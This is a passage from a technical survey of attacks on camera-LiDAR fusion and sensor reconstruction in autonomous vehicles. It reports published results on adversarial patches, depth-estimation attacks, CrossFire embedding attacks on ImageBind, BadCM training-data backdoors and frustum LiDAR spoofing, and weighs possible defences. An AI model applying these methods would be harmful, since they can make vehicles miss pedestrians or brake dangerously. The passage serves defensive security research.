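In the coin example, $X_1$ is right 80% of the time and $X_2$ 90% of the time. The fusion rule always follows $X_2$. The table gives accuracy in per cent for four systems. "Scrambles" means that the attacker makes $X_2$ random without controlling what it shows.

| What the attacker does | Both readings, no switch | Switch that detects any tampering with $X_2$ | Switch that fires when the readings disagree | $X_1$ alone |
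|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90 | 90 | 80 | 80 |
| Flips $X_2$ | 10 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Flips $X_1$ | 90 | 90 | 20 | 20 |
| Flips $X_1$ and scrambles $X_2$ | 50 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Flipping only $X_1$ has no effect while the rule follows $X_2$. If the attacker also scrambles $X_2$, a perfect switch detects this and replaces $X_2$ with a prediction from $X_1$, which is now wrong 80% of the time. The defended system is then right 20% of the time, compared with 50% for the undefended one. This attack depends on triggering the alarm, whereas the slow attacks on drones had to stay below an alarm threshold.

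The defence doesn't make things worse against an attacker who can flip both readings, because that attacker could already bring the undefended system down to 10%. Forced replacement matters most when an attacker can control one sensor precisely but can only disturb the other, as in LiDAR jamming.

A switch triggered by disagreement has a more serious problem because it always ends up following $X_1$. Flipping $X_1$ alone lowers accuracy from 80% to 20%.

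No published study seems to have forced a system with a reconstructor to replace an input stream. The nearest evidence concerns CARLO, a 2020 defence that deletes a detected object if many LiDAR points seem to pass through it, since a solid object would block them. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports simulations in which false points behind a real car made CARLO delete the car as fake. The points needed no particular pattern, and with at most 200 of them the attack removed more than 40% of the targeted objects at 50 metres. CARLO doesn't replace streams, but the attack resembles a forced replacement because the attacker gains by triggering the defence on purpose.

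### Camera patches against a working LiDAR

Forcing a replacement only helps an attacker who can also control the camera. Cheng and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that an attacker can do this. They assumed an attacker with complete knowledge of the detector and tested their printable patches on 375 frames from nuScenes, leaving the LiDAR data unchanged. The table gives mean average precision with and without a patch on the road, and the detector's confidence in a target object with and without a patch on that object.

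| Detector | Patch on the road, precision | Patch on the object, confidence |
|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion (Peking University) | 0.824 → 0.353 | 0.712 → 0.168 |
| BEVFusion (MIT) | 0.886 → 0.553 | 0.714 → 0.219 |
| TransFusion | 0.758 → 0.759 | 0.655 → 0.070 |
| DeepInteraction | 0.807 → 0.808 | 0.658 → 0.110 |
| UVTR | 0.850 → 0.862 | 0.894 → 0.189 |
| PointAugmenting | 0.724 → 0.716 | 0.734 → 0.177 |
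| BEVFormer, camera only | 0.519 → 0.514 | 0.955 → 0.095 |

The road patch was designed for one scene with the car standing still. It harmed only the two BEVFusion models. Pedestrian detection worsened the most, with average precision falling from 0.990 to 0.242 in one model and from 0.989 to 0.337 in the other. The patch on an object hardly affected the detection of other objects.

The LiDAR still recorded the patched objects correctly, but the fusion models' confidence in them fell by 69 to 89%. The camera-only model's confidence fell by 90%, so the real LiDAR gave limited protection against this attack. A system with a predicted LiDAR would probably perform more like the camera-only model, since it has no independent measurement of the object. However, the road patch did not affect the camera-only model, so relying on a camera doesn't expose a detector to every camera attack. Vulnerability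 also depends on how a network spreads its attention over the image.

Cheng and colleagues also tested a physical patch. They photographed three pedestrians on a closed road, with and without a patch, using a camera on a tripod, and inserted the photographs into 30 nuScenes frames with similar geometry. The patch lowered average confidence in the pedestrians from 0.672 to 0.217. The LiDAR data came from the original nuScenes recordings, and no car was driven in the test.

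### Fooling a network that estimates depth

Predicting LiDAR data from a camera depends on estimating distance, and a separate line of research attacks networks that estimate depth from a single image. TriFusion-AE, the network that rebuilds LiDAR scans from three inputs, uses such a depth estimate as one of them. According to *APARATE* (2023), Tesla has built single-camera depth estimation into its Autopilot system.

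*Adversarial Patch Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation Networks* (2020) claims the first physical attack on depth estimation, using a printed pattern that caused wrong depth estimates in the area around it. Early patches affected only a small part of an object, and later work has mostly tried to affect more of it. The patches in *APARATE* aim to falsify the depth of a whole vehicle or pedestrian, or to hide it. *SAAM* (2023) reports a mean depth error of almost 60%, with almost all of the target region affected. If that error is relative to the true distance, a car 20 metres away would appear about 12 metres from its real position.

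Flat patches also tend to fail when the viewpoint changes. To address this, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2024) designed a texture that covers the vehicle in *Physical 3D Adversarial Attacks against Monocular Depth Estimation in Autonomous Driving*. They optimised it to work on different types of vehicle and in rain and fog. The printed textures caused depth errors of more than 10 metres on physical model vehicles.

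These are depth errors, and the number of detections lost to them would depend on the detector. On nuScenes, which allows errors of at most 4 metres, a detector that relied on a depth estimate that was off by 10 metres would miss the real car and might report one where there was none.

The patches in *Physical Adversarial Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation via Shape-Varying Patches* (2024) could move a vehicle forwards or backwards in the depth map, or make it merge with the background, but they worked less well in strong sunlight and poor visibility. In *Projection-based Adversarial Attack using Physics-in-the-Loop Optimization for Monocular Depth Estimation*, Kusakabe, Hirose and colleagues (2025) projected a pattern of light onto an object and adjusted it using measurements from the real scene, which made parts of the object disappear from the depth estimate. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted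 Depth* (2026) is about optical attacks at the camera itself.

### Generated content that the attacker chooses

Patches on a car mostly make something appear to vanish or move, but when the reconstructor is a general image or text generator, an attacker can try to choose the whole output. *Adversarial Attacks to Multi-Modal Models* (Dou, Hu and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with an attack called CrossFire.

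The attack targeted ImageBind, an encoder that turns images, sounds and text into lists of numbers called embeddings. Inputs with similar content get similar embeddings, so a photograph of a tiger and the word "tiger" should end up close together. Other models then generate a picture or text from the embedding. A system that lost its camera could use such a model to reconstruct a picture from sound.

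The attacker starts with a target text such as "A huge tiger" and has a generator turn it into a picture $t_v$. With $v$ for the original image, $\delta$ for the perturbation and $\hat f$ for the embedding scaled to a standard length, CrossFire looks for

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \big\|\hat f(v+\delta) - \hat f(t_v)\big\|^2.$$

An earlier attack matched the image directly to the text. Matching it to a generated picture worked better because embeddings from the same modality are closer to each other. A real photograph of a tiger had a similarity of 0.67 to the generated picture and 0.29 to the text.

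Dou and colleagues tested 100 files from each of four image collections and two sound collections. They counted a generated picture as a success if a classifier chose "A tiger" from ten animal labels, and a generated text if it contained the word "tiger". On ImageNet, a budget of 4/255 produced a tiger in 76% of pictures and 72% of texts. At 16/255 the figures were 98% and 87%, compared with 51% and 47% for the earlier attack. On one of the sound collections, a budget of 0.05 produced a tiger in 94% of pictures and 86% of texts.

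They then applied six defences, five to the images at 16/255 and one to the sounds at 0.05. The table gives the attack's success rate in per cent.

| Defence | Generated pictures | Generated texts |
|---|---|---|
| Images, no defence | 98 | 87 |
| Doubling the image size | 97 | 87 |
| Halving the image size | 97 | 85 |
| Random rotation | 97 | 86 |
| JPEG compression | 91 | 79 |
| Denoising with a diffusion model | 87 | 75 |
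| Sounds, no defence | 94 | 86 |
| Denoising sounds with a diffusion model | 89 | 81 |

Diffusion denoising was the best of the image defences, but it blocked only about one attack in nine. These were replayed attacks, and an adaptive attack could succeed more often.

The attack was much weaker for complicated content. When the target was "A dog is playing ball" and both the dog and the ball had to appear, success at 16/255 fell to 56% for pictures and 14% for texts. A particular street scene would presumably be harder still. Dou and colleagues also report success rates of 92% and 81% when the attacker used ImageBind and the victim used a different encoder, OpenCLIP. These rates may overstate how well the attack transfers, because ImageBind's developers built its image encoder from an OpenCLIP model.

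Dou and colleagues judged the generated content directly and didn't pass it to a fusion model. If they had, a consistency check using the same encoder would probably have missed the attack. The altered sounds had a similarity of 0.97 to the attacker's target, so the encoder would represent both the input and the generated picture as a tiger.

### Backdoors in paired training data

An attacker can also tamper with the reconstructor before anyone uses it. In a *backdoor* attack, the attacker adds altered examples to the training data, and the trained model behaves normally until an input contains a hidden trigger. A developer who buys the paired recordings needed to train a reconstructor, or collects them from the internet, may not know where each one came from.

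In *BadCM*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) attack models that search for text that fits an image, or the reverse. The attacker controls 5% of the training data but not the training process, and wants inputs with the trigger to bring up items from a category the attacker chose. In an image, the trigger is a faint pattern on the objects that matter most for matching the image with its caption. In text, it is a choice of synonyms.

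| Dataset | Normal search, clean model | Normal search, model with backdoor | Attacker's category, image with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| NUS-WIDE | 79.9 | 79.8 | 87.4 |
| MS-COCO | 88.1 | 88.0 | 71.6 |
| IAPR-TC | 67.6 | 67.5 | 67.6 |

Scores are mean average precision out of 100, and the last column counts only items from the attacker's category as correct. The backdoor made normal search at most 0.2 points worse, so a developer who tested the model on ordinary data would not notice it. Triggers in the text were less effective, scoring 65.0 on MS-COCO and 61.3 on IAPR-TC, compared with 77.5 and 75.0 for inserting a conspicuous rare word. Zhang and colleagues report that the backdoor resisted the five defences they tested.

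This evidence is indirect, because search models don't reconstruct anything. But matching images to captions and predicting one sensor from another both involve learning from pairs which features of one stream go with which features of the other. A backdoor in a reconstructor would also be harder to find, because it would stay inactive until the system replaced a sensor's stream with the reconstruction. Tests of the complete system with both sensors working would never run it. An attacker who could force the replacement could choose when to use the backdoor.

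### Making the sensors agree

The attacks described so far change the clean stream, and the reconstructor then spreads the error. An attacker can also make a real LiDAR and a real camera agree, so that nothing triggers the switch.

The *frustum attack*, from Hallyburton and colleagues, spoofs only the LiDAR. A box around a car in a camera image gives the car's direction but not its distance, so in three dimensions the box becomes a pyramid-shaped region, the frustum, that widens with distance from the camera. False LiDAR points anywhere inside the frustum fit the image because they line up with a real car. In one example, the attack placed 20 false points about 7 metres behind a car that had 238 real ones, and the detector reported the car at the false position.

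Spoofing that ignored the image succeeded less than 5% of the time against three of the four fusion detectors in that test. Hallyburton and colleagues tried the frustum attack in more than 75 million simulated cases based on KITTI, and it worked against every detector they tested. Nearly all the cars between 15 and 40 metres away were "attackable", meaning that at least one combination of distance and number of points (up to 200) produced a false object. This figure assumes that the attacker picks the best combination, so it isn't the chance that a single attempt works. On average, the smallest number of points that worked was generally below 20. At 35 metres, the attack could also make about half of the real cars disappear from the output of every detector except one.

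Three existing defences missed most of the successful attacks. CARLO missed 92 to 100%, depending on the detector, and a second defence missed 90%. ShadowCatcher, which looks for objects without a normal LiDAR shadow, missed 58 to 91% and also rejected most of the real objects. Hallyburton and colleagues rebuilt all three defences because the original code wasn't public, so the originals might perform somewhat differently. They argued that a fourth defence, which compares the camera with the LiDAR, would also fail, but they didn't test it.

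They also simulated attacks over several frames. Two seconds of false points created a vehicle that seemed to be on a collision course, and the tracking software accepted eight of the ten false detections. In a driving simulator, the Baidu Apollo software made the car brake hard and stop in the middle of its lane. The physical evidence is more limited, because real equipment placed a cluster of false points behind a car and moved it nearer and further away only while the victim's LiDAR and the attacker's device both stood still.

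A system with a reconstructor could remove these false points by discarding the LiDAR data, if its switch were triggered. A switch that compared the LiDAR data with a camera-based prediction might catch a false car 20 metres behind the real one. Smaller shifts would be harder to catch, because in Yang's experiment the predicted LiDAR features were often wrong by more than half a metre and sometimes by more than four metres.

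Khan and Hasan (2026) digitally simulated an attack on both camera and LiDAR in *Cross-Modal Phantom*. They inserted an object into the camera image and a matching cluster of points into the LiDAR scan, at the same place 20 to 40 metres ahead. In 342 of 400 KITTI scenes (85.5%), the detector reported the object with a confidence above 0.5. The rate was 88% for cars and 83% for pedestrians. A real attacker would also have to synchronise both signals on a moving vehicle.

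Khan and Hasan don't report a run with only one sensor altered, so their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of agreement between the sensors. They describe their detector, PointPillars, as part of a fusion system that attaches image features to the LiDAR points, but Hallyburton and colleagues list it as a LiDAR-only model and found that LiDAR spoofing alone could fool it. The false points may therefore have caused most of the attack's effect. Replacing the LiDAR with a prediction from the camera wouldn't be a reliable defence against the full attack, since the false object would still be in the camera image.

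### Four possible replies

Predicting the untrusted stream from several clean streams would force the attacker to change more than one of them. Suppose the coin system replaces $X_2$ with the majority of three clean readings, each right 80% of the time with independent errors. The majority is right 89.6% of the time with no attack, 70.4% when the attacker flips one reading, and 29.6% when the attacker flips two. With a single clean reading, one flip reduces accuracy to 20%.

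The calculation depends on the readings being independent, and those from a second camera may not be. *DepthVanish* (2025) describes a patch that fools networks that estimate depth from a pair of cameras, in both digital and physical tests. Its targets include RAFT-Stereo, which an earlier patch had failed to fool in physical tests. The drone experiments tested independent streams more directly. Park and Yoo's system worked well with independent references but missed most attacks when some references failed together. Yang and colleagues tested a switch with three streams under adaptive attack, but they attacked only one stream at a time, and their system did not make predictions.

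A reconstructor could also estimate its own uncertainty, so that the fusion model gives less weight to uncertain predictions. ModalPatch does this, but Li and colleagues tested it only with frames missing at random, not under attack. If a network computes the uncertainty from the clean stream, changes to that stream can also alter the estimate. An attacker could look for a perturbation that makes the prediction wrong and the estimated uncertainty low. The image purifier SSNI had a similar weakness in its noise estimates.

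Adversarial training is more developed for depth estimators than for other reconstructors. Some of the researchers behind the camera patches published a method in 2023 for training depth networks against physical attacks, which Cheng and colleagues cite. It applies to networks that learn without depth labels, and a camera-to-LiDAR reconstructor could probably use something similar. Such training may greatly reduce precision on clean data, judging by how much Wang and colleagues' fusion detector lost. A defender would also have to train the reconstructor and the fusion model together, since an attacker can target the two as a combined system.

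The last defense is to limit how long the system trusts a prediction. Choi and colleagues' drones needed such a limit because their software sensors drifted within seconds, but the tests measured drift, not the effect of attacks on the sensors that supported the prediction. A limit that suits a drone may be too long for a car, because the simulated frustum attacks needed only one or two seconds to change the tracking software's estimates. When the limit expires, the vehicle must do something safe without the missing stream, usually stop or land. An attacker who can trigger this response can therefore make the vehicle stop or land at will.
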